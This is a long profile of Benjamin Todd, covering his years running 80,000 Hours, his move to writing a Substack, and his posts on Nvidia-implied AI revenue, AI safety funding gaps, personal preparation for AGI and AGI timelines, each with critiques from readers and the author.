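# Benjamin Todd's Substack: how it began after he stopped running 80,000 Hours, and what it covers

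## From running 80,000 Hours to writing independently, 2011 to May 2024

Benjamin Todd writes about careers and artificial intelligence. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches and gives advice on careers that do good, and ran it for about ten years before stepping down as chief executive in May 2022. Since May 2024 he has published a newsletter under his own name on Substack, which hosts posts online and emails them to subscribers. Most posts are about how soon very capable AI will arrive and what individuals should do about it.

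80,000 Hours is named after the rough length of a working life, which Todd calculated as 2,000 hours a year for 40 years in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The organisation grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It publishes research and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one on one. In his online biography, Todd credits it with moving more than 3,000 people into more useful careers. Such figures are hard to check because nobody knows what those people would have done otherwise, and Todd has called the evidence from the early years messy.

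### The founding and the job

Todd described the founding of 80,000 Hours in an interview that the organisation recorded in June 2022 and released late in 2023. As an Oxford student in 2009, he heard the philosopher Toby Ord argue that some charities do a thousand times more good per pound than others. About a week later he joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. He reasoned that if charities differed that much, careers probably did too. He was then deciding between a PhD in climate economics and a job in finance. At a committee meeting, he mentioned that he wanted to give a talk on the subject and learned that another member, the philosopher Will MacAskill, was planning the same talk. They wrote it together and gave it in February 2011 to an audience of 20 or 25, of whom perhaps six later changed careers.

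80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists Todd as "president and cofounder", while his own website lists him as "founder". In the interview, Todd said that one listener, Richard Batty, urged MacAskill to set up an organisation, and the two of them started one that summer with Matt Gibb and Robbie Shade, under the name High Impact Careers. Todd, by his own account, was not very involved in those months, but he came back in August or September and took charge. He hated the name. A helper suggested 70,000 Hours, after the opening line of a paper by MacAskill. A friend of Todd's who taught poetry thought 80,000 had a better rhythm, and MacAskill changed the paper to match.

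80,000 Hours launched in November 2011 with a press campaign about "earning to give", the idea that a banker who donates heavily may do more good than a charity worker. The campaign got a lot of coverage, and people associated the group with the idea for years, though Todd's half of the original talk had been about research, policy and advocacy. He came to think the campaign was probably a mistake. He said in the interview that news stories shaped what people thought of 80,000 Hours but brought in few people who seriously intended to change careers.

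From the beginning, Todd preferred text that the organisation published itself. A blog was among its first projects, and he had tried to persuade Giving What We Can to start one too, arguing that an article can reach many more people than a talk at no extra cost. He looked back most fondly on the period after the summer of 2015, when 80,000 Hours joined Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up programme. The team suspended its one-on-one advice, and about five people concentrated on the website. Todd wrote much of the career guide, the site's central series of articles, during a working trip to Thailand with two colleagues. Yearly web traffic grew from about 100,000 in 2014 to about 1.5 million in 2017.

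Traffic then stopped growing and did not pass its 2017 level until 2020. Meanwhile, Todd and his colleagues added a podcast, a job board and a headhunting service, brought back the one-on-one advice, and moved the whole team to California and back. By mid-2022 he was managing four programmes and almost 30 staff.

### The handover of May 2022

Todd announced the change in a short letter to readers (80,000 Hours, 2022). He wrote that after ten years in the role he had become "less excited about overseeing several aspects of the organisation's on-going operation". He and his colleagues had asked the board to work out who should lead, and it recommended Howie Lempel, then chief of staff, as the best person to take the organisation to its next level of scale. The letter does not give the board's reasons.

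Lempel was to become chief executive that week, with about a month to complete the handover. Todd became President, a post without set responsibilities, in which he hoped to concentrate on "my most valuable contributions". He listed these as writing, helping with outreach, and advising on strategy and the website. He also had a growing list of other effective altruism projects he wanted to explore. Nothing in the letter suggests that he was planning his own publication.

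He explained his reasons more fully in the June 2022 interview, recorded within weeks of the letter. By his account, his motivation had been slipping since about 2017, half of his time in charge. He most liked writing and spreading ideas. For most of the organisation's history he had been both chief executive and the author of much of its central content, and each new programme left him less time to write. He thought 80,000 Hours was harder to run than most organisations of its size because each of its four programmes had something like its own chief executive. It now needed someone who wanted management to be their main work.

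Other causes were more personal. The move to California had left him less willing to make sacrifices for the job, and flat web traffic had lowered his morale. He also craved variety, and work that was fresh in 2014 had become routine by the tenth annual review. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had worked with him for almost a decade and did not press him on any of this, but the account is consistent with the letter. Todd also said that the tension between writing and running the organisation went back almost to the start.

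He did get to write more, at first for 80,000 Hours. The archive of his work there has entries from seven months of 2023, including a new series on the foundations of the organisation's advice and several articles on useful skills. It has entries from only two months of 2024, the year the Substack began.

### FTX, and a survey of the field

The two years after the handover were bad for effective altruism. In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Lempel had led 80,000 Hours for about six months when Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that hosted it and several other EA projects, made him interim head of its British arm to deal with the consequences. A year later, 80,000 Hours advertised for a successor and announced that Lempel was leaving for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which advised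 the foundation Good Ventures on its grants. 80,000 Hours (2024) named Niel Bowerman, who had helped with the 2011 press campaign, as the new chief executive in January 2024. The people who chose him consulted Todd as a former chief executive, but there is no sign that Todd wanted the job back.

Todd responded to FTX in March 2023 with a post on what he had changed his mind about, *My updates on effective altruism after FTX*. He has kept it on his homepage among the writing he is more proud of, next to an introduction to effective altruism, so he does not appear to have disowned the movement. The journalist Jay Michaelson, an admirer, credited him with "long, serious self-examination" over the scandal when introducing a 2026 interview (Michaelson, *Benjamin Todd*).

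At the end of February 2024, Todd attended two gatherings on catastrophic risks in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he held at least 25 one-on-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He summarized what he had heard in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024), which he posted on 6 May on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. The post received about 190 karma, which is a sum of weighted votes rather than a count of readers. Todd chose the people he spoke to and could not name them, so the post is a report of insider opinion rather than a formal survey.

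Much of it concerned AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing great harm. Many people had entered the field, a good number of them junior, so it was probably now short of mentors and managers. Todd thought it plausible that the community worried somewhat too much about misalignment, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, and too little about deliberate misuse or the concentration of power. Many people he met said communication was the biggest problem facing both AI safety and effective altruism. He also suspected that people were neglecting measures that would help if transformative AI (AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution) came in under three years, though he acknowledged that most people could do little in that case.

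Todd's claims about funding drew the sharpest argument. He wrote that funding had become still more concentrated in Open Philanthropy since FTX, and it seemed plausible to him that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy's. A commenter, Robi Rahman, replied that this could hold only if Open Philanthropy was allocating its grants very inefficiently. Todd answered that if the community has $20 billion to give away and a second funder's independent judgement improves future decisions by 10 per cent, that alone is worth $2 billion. He made a similar estimate for talent, which a community with more than one funder would find easier to attract and keep. He added that because $1 billion was about 5 per cent of Open Philanthropy's capital, the new funder would need to find only one overlooked grant, twice as good as the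 usual marginal one, for every 20 that Open Philanthropy made.

Another commenter, Jason, objected that the newcomer would have to find such grants consistently and cheaply, and that Open Philanthropy would adjust its own giving in response, so some of the new money would pay for things Open Philanthropy would have funded anyway. Todd conceded both points and said it might take more than $1 billion. He kept his general claim because any one of his three routes would be enough. The weakest part of his argument is the 10 per cent figure, which he offered as an illustration, without evidence.

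One reader complained that all but three of the bullet points were about AI. Todd replied that over 60 per cent of EA resources for catastrophic risks now seemed to go to AI or to problems stemming from it. He added that he was especially interested in AI and had asked more about it.

The last item on his list, introduced with "Randomly", was that former leaders and managers seemed to be going back to "object level work", the movement's phrase for doing research and similar work directly instead of managing others who do it. He named nobody, but in the comments Ryan Carey suggested several people, including Todd, and cautioned that their reasons probably differed. Jeff Kaufman guessed that people who preferred hands-on work had gone into management because experienced managers were scarce, and were now free to go back. Kaufman's guess partly fits Todd, who had preferred writing. But Todd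 had run 80,000 Hours from its first year because he helped start it, and in 2022 he attributed his departure to the job and himself and didn't mention managers becoming easier to find.

### The start of the Substack

The oldest known posts on Todd's Substack date from early May 2024, within days of the forum summary. In June 2026, *Benjamin Todd*, a page in the newsletter directory Reletter, listed the newsletter as two years old, with 28 issues, which is consistent with that date. There is no known launch announcement or founding statement, so Todd's reasons for choosing Substack can only be inferred, unlike his reasons for leaving the chief executive's job.

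Leaving the job gave Todd time to write, but it does not explain why he chose Substack, since he kept publishing at 80,000 Hours for much of the two years in between. A distinction he drew in the 2022 interview may help explain the choice. The 80,000 Hours blog at first followed what he called the magazine model, in which writers cover whatever is interesting and readers make up their own minds. Later, every article had to fit the overall advice and represent the whole organisation, and he found it very hard to hire people who could write that way. A personal newsletter allows the earlier approach again, though Todd was discussing how to run a website and did not say he wanted such an outlet for himself.

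Todd's descriptions of the newsletter have narrowed over time. On a version of his homepage online by March 2025, he said he wrote about "life during transformative AI, doing good and other topics". A later version, from before his book came out in May 2026, gives the topic as "what's happening with AI and what to do about it". In April 2026 the research group Forethought recommended the newsletter on its own Substack under the line "Trying to understand AGI and what to do about it". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.) Todd probably wrote that line himself, because several other newsletters on Forethought's list have first-person descriptions. By June 2026 Reletter's directory listed the newsletter as "A guide to the AI transition".

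Each of these wordings may be older than its first known appearance, and the directory is the only source for the last one. In this order, they stop listing "doing good" as a separate subject, and they describe Todd first as trying to understand AGI and later as offering a guide. The posts narrowed before the descriptions did. All twelve that Todd published between late December 2024 and mid-July 2025 were about AI or robots.

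## The first posts, 2024: AI markets, funding gaps and personal preparation

Two of Todd's Substack posts from May 2024 are about the stock market. He wanted to know how much investors expected AI to grow, and how that compared with what people in effective altruism expected.

### What Nvidia's share price implied about AI revenue

Nvidia makes most of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and its share price reflects the profits investors expect it to make. *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars* (Todd, 2024) estimates the AI software sales needed to justify that price.

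He began by estimating how far Nvidia's earnings would have to rise relative to other companies' earnings. This comparison let him roughly cancel out the discount rate, which investors use to reduce the value of future profits, provided Nvidia was about as risky as other companies. At Nvidia's profit margins at the time, AI chip sales would have to pass about $180 billion a year and then grow at an average pace, reaching around $200 billion by 2027. If margins fell or rivals took some of the market, total chip sales would have to be even higher.

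Other hardware and electricity add about 80 per cent to the $200 billion of spending on chips, bringing the total to $360 billion. The software companies that rent the chips typically spend at least another 40 per cent on staff, which raises it to about $500 billion. Data centre owners and software companies would need that much revenue just to break even. To earn normal profits, they would need about $800 billion a year, four times the spending on chips. Todd also assumed that AI companies capture a quarter of what their products are worth to customers, so customers would have to value those products at more than $3 trillion a year.

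Todd based the deadline on how long the chips last. If a company spends $100 billion on chips that last four years, it must earn at least $25 billion a year from them to recover the purchase price. He calculated that software revenue would therefore have to reach these levels before 2028. He thought the figures were high, since they required a big increase from 2024, but low for anyone who expected AI to start automating a large fraction of jobs before 2030.

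Readers on the EA Forum objected that Todd had drawn too many conclusions from one share price. One commenter, Grayden, pointed out that a share price depends on profits, so any estimate of revenue needs an assumption about margins. The same price could also reflect profits that come soon or late. The price was consistent with Todd's scenario but did not imply it. Another commenter, Wayne Chang, added that investors might expect $180 billion of sales in 2027 or only in 2035, and that a lower discount rate would reduce the sales needed to justify the price.

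Todd replied that he was offering a plausible scenario and had not claimed to prove it. He had assumed that revenue would keep growing at its five-year average of about 35 per cent a year, and had checked that this roughly matched analysts' forecasts. He thought the broad conclusion would hold under plausible changes to the assumptions. Nvidia's margins, for instance, were already very high, and if they fell, the chip market would have to be even bigger to justify the share price. This argument covers margins but not timing, because if investors expected the profits later, sales in 2027 could fall well short of $200 billion without the price being wrong. Todd conceded that he might need to hedge more in the title, and edited the forum version.

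Chang also disliked the step from revenue to value. It multiplied the headline figure by four, and few people understand what trillions of dollars of "consumer value" means, whereas they can compare hundreds of billions in sales with those of earlier industries. Todd answered that by value he meant the most that customers would be willing to pay, and that he wanted a figure more comparable to GDP. He had received conflicting advice on how to calculate the effect on GDP. The revenue figure is more reliable, because the value figure depends entirely on the assumption that companies capture a quarter of the value.

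Todd's estimate of chip sales now looks too low. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said in March 2026 that he expected at least $1 trillion in revenue from Nvidia's current and next generations of AI chips through 2027. Even spread over three years, that is more than $300 billion a year for one company. By Todd's ratios, software would have to bring in over $800 billion a year to avoid losses on that spending, and about $1.3 trillion for normal profits. We can't tell from chip sales whether it will earn that much, since they only show what Nvidia's customers are prepared to bet. In 2024 Todd told a reader on Substack that it probably made sense for chip spending to run a couple of years ahead of revenue, but that he would not be surprised if revenue fell short and chip spending crashed.

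### The crash argument and the dispute over selling AI shares

Three days after the Nvidia post, Todd published *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), in which he considered the effects of such a crash. His simplest reason for expecting one was that stocks often crash. Nvidia's fell 60 per cent in 2022 alone.

He also used the options market. Implied volatility is the size of the yearly swings in a share's price that traders appear to expect, judging by what they pay for options on it. Nvidia's was about 60 per cent, which Todd said meant about a 15 per cent chance of a fall of more than half within a year. He did not show his working, but the standard model of share prices gives a similar answer. It treats the logarithm of the price as normally distributed, with the implied volatility as the standard deviation over one year:

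- A halving of the price is a change of ln 0.5, or −0.69.
- In this model the median outcome is below the average by half the square of the volatility, which is 0.18. If investors expect an average return of 10 per cent, the median change is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08.
- A halving is therefore 0.61 below the median, or 0.61 / 0.60 = 1.02 standard deviations. A normal variable falls at least that far below its median about 15 per cent of the time.

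If the expected return is zero, the chance is nearly 20 per cent. Both figures are for the price at the end of the year, and a temporary dip below half during the year is more likely.

Todd added that busts seem more likely after a share has risen a lot. Charles Dillon, a commenter, asked whether he thought options traders were unaware of this. Todd agreed that the risk was probably already in the price, though he thought markets were least efficient during big booms and busts. Another reader looked up a different measure based on option prices, which put the chance nearer 5 per cent, but someone else distrusted the data.

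Todd's more specific worry came from the revenue targets in his first post. Investors might sell if AI revenue failed to double in a given year, which could happen even as the technology improved if businesses were slow to adopt it. He still thought the market was underpricing AI's long-term impact, which is compatible with investors being too optimistic about the next couple of years. He disclosed that about half his equity exposure was in AI companies, especially chip makers.

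He feared that a crash would damage AI safety much as the 2022 crypto crash had damaged effective altruism, though less severely. Many donors' wealth rose and fell with AI shares. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures still had old investments in Meta, and other donors had stakes in the AI company Anthropic. Other shares and crypto would probably fall at the same time, so donors' capital might halve. The public might also decide that people who had warned about AI had fallen for another bubble, and policy could be harder to change for some years.

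Todd did not think that reaction would be rational. A 50 per cent fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his forecast for transformative AI, but it would barely change how much he thought should go into AI safety. The harm to the field could still spread as groups cut projects and morale fell, leading to quarrels within the community and then to more hostile press coverage. He offered few remedies beyond advising organisations to plan for a fall in donations and advocates to be careful about hyping short-term capabilities.

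Commenters debated whether people who fund AI safety should own AI shares at all. Greg Colbourn compared those who do to climate donors who invest in oil companies. He worried mainly about conflicts of interest, because people whose fortunes depend on AI companies have a reason to support them and to resist any attempt to stop AI development. MichaelStJules suggested that donors hold the shares in a charitable fund, so that they had less to gain personally. Colbourn replied that the hope of giving away a billion dollars could bias someone too.

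Todd wrote that he was "pretty worried" about bias and credibility too, but he thought selling would be extremely expensive. If AI companies make up 5 per cent of a stock index and transformative AI raises their share to 50 per cent, AI shares will have grown ten times as much as the index. Someone who held the index would end up with a tenth of what an AI investor has, and someone who avoided AI shares would end up with about a twentieth. Selling would not fully protect the field from a crash either, since donors' other investments would probably fall too and advocates could still look like alarmists.

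Todd's estimate of a 90 per cent loss depends heavily on the starting figure of 5 per cent. MichaelStJules had pointed out in the same discussion that seven big technology companies, most of them with large AI businesses, made up about 30 per cent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If AI companies start at 30 per cent and rise to 50, the index investor ends up with 60 per cent of what the AI investor has, a loss of 40 per cent. Todd's larger figure requires a narrow definition of an AI company, which is defensible because much of the big technology companies' value in 2024 came from older products.

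Todd and Colbourn disagreed more deeply about whether anyone could use the money. Colbourn expected AI shares to soar, but thought everyone might be dead within months of that. Todd thought that unless the chance of catastrophe was very high, much of the money's value could come from what donors did with it after transformative AI arrived. Another commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis, suggested that a sufficiently pessimistic donor should hold investments that rise when AI shares fall, because a crash would mean more time and the donor would then have money to use. Todd concluded that the drawbacks of owning AI shares did not seem large enough to outweigh the possible gains, but said he felt "uneasy about it."

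The crash had not happened by April 2026. The Information put Nvidia's market value at $4.46 trillion, about twice what it was when Todd wrote, and quoted a UBS analyst who thought the shares should be worth five times as much. Something with a 15 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, so this is little evidence against his estimate. Donors who ignored Colbourn and kept their Nvidia shares did well, though his objection was not about returns.

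### The funding gaps of December 2024

Todd wrote for donors again on 21 December 2024. He was better informed this time, having just served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where he helped to assess applicants and advise on grants. Much of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd) argued that money for AI safety had not kept pace with the field's growth, and described where the gaps were.

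More than half of the philanthropic money came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of work. By Todd's own classification, they included:

- a number of think tanks on the American right, among them the Foundation for American Innovation
- questions that would remain even if AI were aligned, including whether digital minds can be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth
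- the rationality community, including the forum LessWrong and the organisation that runs it, Lightcone
- outreach to high-school students.

Good Ventures was also not funding, or only partly funding, many think tanks outside the United States, because they did not want to seem under American influence. Todd thought it was probably also giving too little to technical research groups, partly because it had struggled to hire people to work on those grants. It could not contribute to political campaigns because the law bars foundations from doing so.

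Todd guessed that many organisations in these categories could seek money from only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. He estimated that in the SFF round their funding bar, the minimum good per dollar a funder will accept, was 1.5 to 3 times higher. If he was right, a donor could do 1.5 to 3 times as much good by funding the best projects left without money in these categories as by funding projects that only just cleared the bar elsewhere.

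SFF had planned to give away $5 million to $15 million in the round but allocated over $19 million. Todd still saw funding gaps. SecureBio, which works on preventing engineered pandemics, received $250,000, and he would have been happy to see it get $1 million. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also received $250,000, though its budget was in the millions. The Center for AI Safety and its political arm together received $2.7 million and could have used more.

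His range of 1.5 to 3 is one participant's estimate from one round of grants, and he did not show how he reached it. Good projects should be easy to find in an area that Good Ventures left for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work, but the apparent gap might not be a good opportunity if it left because it found the work weak. Todd acknowledged that some organisations had fallen below the bar, but answered that Open Philanthropy, which made those judgements, was "not infallible". He argued more convincingly that a large adviser with limited staff can easily miss a new group that needs less than $250,000, and that a small donor who finds one early can pass it on to Open Philanthropy to expand.

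Todd thought money given immediately could do an unusual amount of good, because he expected other donors to arrive and the most pressing gaps to be better covered within a couple of years. Chip shares had risen by 2026, so donors who held them had more to give. But that alone would not help the groups on his list, because the largest donor had stopped supporting them while it still had plenty of money.

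### Preparing for AGI as an individual

The next day he published *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (Todd, 2024). By July 2025 it had the most likes of the twelve posts on the Substack's front page, and the funding post had the fewest. He went through the preparation post's advice point by point in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*, released in August 2025.

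A common reason for not preparing for AGI is that it will bring either death or abundance, and personal savings won't matter in either case. Todd accepted that this might be true, but argued that people should plan only for the scenarios in which their choices matter, unless the others make up something like 99 per cent of the possibilities.

His main financial advice was to save. Someone who spends everything will have no pension if AGI comes late, while someone who saves unnecessarily misses perhaps an extra holiday each year. He cited Merton's portfolio problem, a standard model of how much to save and invest, and said that even a substantial chance of money becoming useless raises the recommended spending by only 1 or 2 per cent. He did not say what this was a percentage of. If he meant percentage points of wealth, the measure Merton's model uses, the increase is large for someone who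 would normally spend 4 per cent of their wealth a year. He also argued, without relying on the model, that money might become more useful. If AI sets off a huge investment boom, capital will be scarce and returns very high, so savings might grow a hundredfold and buy things that nobody can buy now, such as extra years of healthy life. The post also covers targeted investments and long-term fixed-rate debt, which could pay off in such a boom.

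Todd recommended becoming a citizen of a country likely to have a large share of the wealth that AI creates, such as the United States or a close ally, because governments may redistribute that wealth and will probably favour their own citizens. He expected redistribution to continue because welfare systems tend to persist and voters whose wages were falling would demand it, though an authoritarian government could ignore them. He thought US citizenship might take five to seven years from arrival on a work visa, so someone who moved in 2025 could perhaps apply in 2030. He told the Future of Life Institute that he was not doing this himself because it was too much of a personal sacrifice, and that he might come to regret that decision.

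Todd also suggested getting to know a few people who follow AI closely and take the more dramatic scenarios seriously, so that there is someone to ask how good a new model is. He drew on his experience of Covid, when he moved to the countryside in time. He wished he had acted a week sooner at 80,000 Hours, which had prepared advice on the pandemic. He warned that rapid AI progress might feel like the first weeks of Covid, but without an end. For resilience, he recommended exercise, time with friends, a good therapist and regular breaks from the news. He also liked the idea of a home outside the city, which would be calmer and somewhat safer in a pandemic or a nuclear crisis.

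Much of this advice would still help if AGI arrived late, because savings, friends, good health and well-informed contacts are useful in any decade. The case for borrowing to invest is weaker, because the debt remains if the boom never comes. Emigrating to get a share of AI wealth is also a gamble, unless the person wanted to move anyway. The rise in Nvidia's shares has so far favoured people who invested in AI, but it isn't evidence for or against the advice about citizenship or falling wages. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a later EA Forum post, recommends Todd's guide but suggests spending much less time and money on its own checklist of emergency preparations, perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds, before going back to helping prevent the disasters.

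Todd also advised people to think about the order in which they do things. Anything that AI will do much better in five years can wait, and anything that would put a person in a stronger position before AGI should come first. He applied this to having children, though he warned that the idea was controversial. A couple who would be equally happy to start a family now or in five years might wait. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had used the same reasoning when he chose to write more about AI rather than effective altruism. If an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself) was close, writing about AI would be extremely valuable, and if it was not, he could write about effective altruism later.

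## AGI timelines and career advice, 2025 and 2026

Between February and April 2025 Todd published several posts arguing that AGI might be only a few years away. The main one, *The case for AGI by 2030*, appeared on Substack on 6 April. Two shorter posts had already introduced much of its evidence.

### Reasoning models and time horizons

In *Teaching AI to reason*, posted on 12 February, Todd disputed the common view of AI as a chatbot that writes good emails but cannot really think. Developers had begun to train models using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, and if the final answer is right, it is adjusted to reason more like that. This improved results on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and other people cannot, even with half an hour on Google. OpenAI's GPT-4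 did little better than guessing in 2023. Late in 2024, the company's first reasoning model, o1, scored 70 per cent, about as well as the PhDs.

The second post, on 20 March, was about a graph from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, security and AI engineering. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. This was a few seconds for GPT-2, a few minutes for GPT-4 and just under an hour for the best models of early 2025. Todd thought this explained why models that could answer PhD-level questions had automated so few jobs. Most jobs involve long projects, other people and a lot of context, rather than a list of one-hour tasks.

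### The argument for 2030

*The case for AGI by 2030* names four drivers of progress, all of which Todd expected to continue until at least 2028.

The first was larger base models. Each year companies trained them with over four times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms made that power go about three times further. Together these multiplied "effective compute" by 12 each year. At that rate, a 300,000-fold increase, Todd's estimate of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, takes about five years. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a second leap of the same size would be possible around 2028. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had projected that training such a model would cost about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of profits.

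Training models to reason had barely begun. The Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on computing power for this stage of training its R1 model, so richer companies could spend a thousand times more. They were also unlikely to run out of data, because a model can attempt 100,000 maths problems and its developer can train the next model on the correct solutions.

Models could also think for longer. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of an hour. He expected that in 2026 a customer could pay 100,000 times the normal price for an answer and get performance that would otherwise arrive in 2028.

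The last driver was agent scaffolding, software that gives a model a memory and tools so that it can plan, act and revise its plan. Small gains in reliability matter a lot for agents. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task 12 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent per step it completes the task 82 per cent of the time.

Todd extended METR's trend and expected that by the end of 2028 AI would handle tasks that take people several weeks. That figure depends heavily on how fast the time horizon doubles. If it starts at one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, as it did before 2024, it reaches about 86 hours, or two working weeks. Doubling every four months would bring it to about 2,400 hours, more than a working year.

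Todd cared less about whether anyone would call such systems AGI than about whether they could speed up AI research. He thought they might do so before they could do most other remote jobs, because AI research happens on computers, AI companies understand it best, and they badly want to automate it.

### Why progress would otherwise slow

None of these drivers can grow at such rates for long. After a $10 billion training run, the next tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and the one after that trillions. AI chips were on course to use 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, and ten times as many would need 40 per cent. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, mostly by using capacity that then went to phones, but fifty times as many would be very hard. Research staff are also limited, because each discovery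 makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs a workforce that keeps multiplying. OpenAI had already grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

Todd expected these limits to take effect between 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI would be earning enough to pay for its own growth and doing some of the researchers' work, or progress would slow. Breakthroughs are most likely while computing power and staff are growing fastest, so if AGI had not arrived by about 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year would fall. He gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though his estimate of the chance of AGI ranged from 30 to 80 per cent depending on the day.

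Todd exaggerated how sharply AI progress would slow if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly. He wrote that if each grew by 50 per cent a year instead of tripling, a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take over 14 years instead of two and a half. But tripling both multiplies effective compute by 9 a year, and increasing both by 50 per cent multiplies it by 2.25. The leap would therefore take ln 9 / ln 2.25 = 2.7 times as long, or about seven years.

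Todd revised the article in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which estimates that two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years. That estimate is about right. In the new version, money is less of a constraint because the leading AI companies' revenue has grown from over $10 billion a year to about $100 billion. The supply of chips is a bigger constraint, since AI already uses about half of TSMC's most advanced capacity and only ASML makes the lithography machines that new factories need.

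The revision also adds a middle scenario, which Todd had mentioned in 2025 only as a qualification to his two outcomes. He now gives 40 per cent to transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent to a slower path that reaches it before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else, including decades of near-normality. He says each figure can move by 25 points depending on the day. For a reader planning around the newer numbers, the danger does not necessarily pass after 2030.

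### What the experts expected

*Shortening AGI timelines*, posted on 9 April 2025, reviews expert forecasts. Todd wanted to defer to experts but found that each group had its own drawbacks. The forecasts below are those he considered in the article, the review and his replies to readers, and all are now out of date.

| Group | Forecast at the time | Todd's reasons for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of AI companies | January 2025: "powerful capabilities" in two to three years (Amodei); AGI in three to five (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) | Probably too optimistic, as Amodei seemed to have been before |
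| AI researchers | 2023 survey: 25% chance by 2032 of AI that does every task better than people, but 50% chance of automating all jobs only by 2116 | Inconsistent answers; no expertise in forecasting; expected simple Python programming in 2025, when AI could probably do it already |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | Average wait for AGI down from 50 years to five within four years | Problems with the site's definition of AGI |
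| Superforecasters, people with excellent records on political questions | 2022: 50% chance of AGI by 2081 | Made before ChatGPT; badly wrong about computing power; little knowledge of AI; skill at short-range politics may not carry over |

Todd concluded that AGI by 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. He argued that if 30 per cent of experts think a plane will explode, passengers shouldn't conclude that it won't. One reader asked why the article opened with predictions from company heads if Todd put so little weight on what AI researchers thought. Todd replied that his argument did not rest on the company heads. He was right, because it rests on the four drivers and their limits. The quotations still gave sceptics an easy objection, because chief executives have an incentive to impress investors.

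Most of the more recent timelines are much shorter. Hassabis said in June 2026 that AGI was "only a few years out". According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to automate coding between about 2027 and 2030 and to surpass human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years later. According to *Paul Christiano*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Ege Erdil, who wrote the best-known case for timelines of several decades, now has a median of 2040 for full automation. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per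 cent, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it at more than 50 per cent. These are the views of prominent individuals and one small group, so they do not show what AI researchers or superforecasters in general now think.

### Objections and replies

Todd set out what he considered the best argument against his view. Reinforcement learning needs answers that someone can check quickly, and much valuable work doesn't produce them. AI might therefore become superhuman at maths and coding but remain poor at long, vague projects that depend on context. If coding is half of an engineer's job and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the engineer's output still wouldn't double.

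In 2025 Todd's main reply to the objection that AI struggles with messy work was METR's graph, which showed models getting better at longer tasks. He argued that longer tasks need more context and more abstract thinking. This reply was weak, because a longer software task with a clear test of success is not necessarily a messier one. He also said that people can break long tasks into short ones. By 2026 he could add that METR had found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection. He quoted the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin, who in January 2026 dismissed most of what AI wrote as "garbage" and in May said that agents were doing weeks or months of expert financial work in hours or days. In July, Todd's former colleague Wiblin (2026) still counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

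Todd called agency the most uncertain of the four drivers in 2025. A reader pointed to ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles on which ordinary people averaged 60 per cent and GPT-4.5 scored zero. Todd had complained in February that critics such as Gary Marcus judged AI by outdated models, but these scores were for current ones. He responded to doubts about agency by arguing that better base models would improve perception and better reasoning would improve reliability. Pokémon gives a rough idea of how agency has improved since then. Claude 3.7 was terrible at the game in early 2025, and in spring 2026 Todd wrote that frontier models still couldn't match children. By October, Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours, around human level, using only what was on the screen.

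Other readers distrusted the benchmarks. When researchers gave leading models the problems from the March 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the exam, none scored above 5 per cent. Todd accepted that models might have seen test questions in training and that benchmarks measure messy work poorly. He had also cited a paper reporting that an AI tool made top materials scientists 80 per cent more productive. MIT later said it had no confidence in the data, and the revised article on 80,000 Hours includes a note about the retraction.

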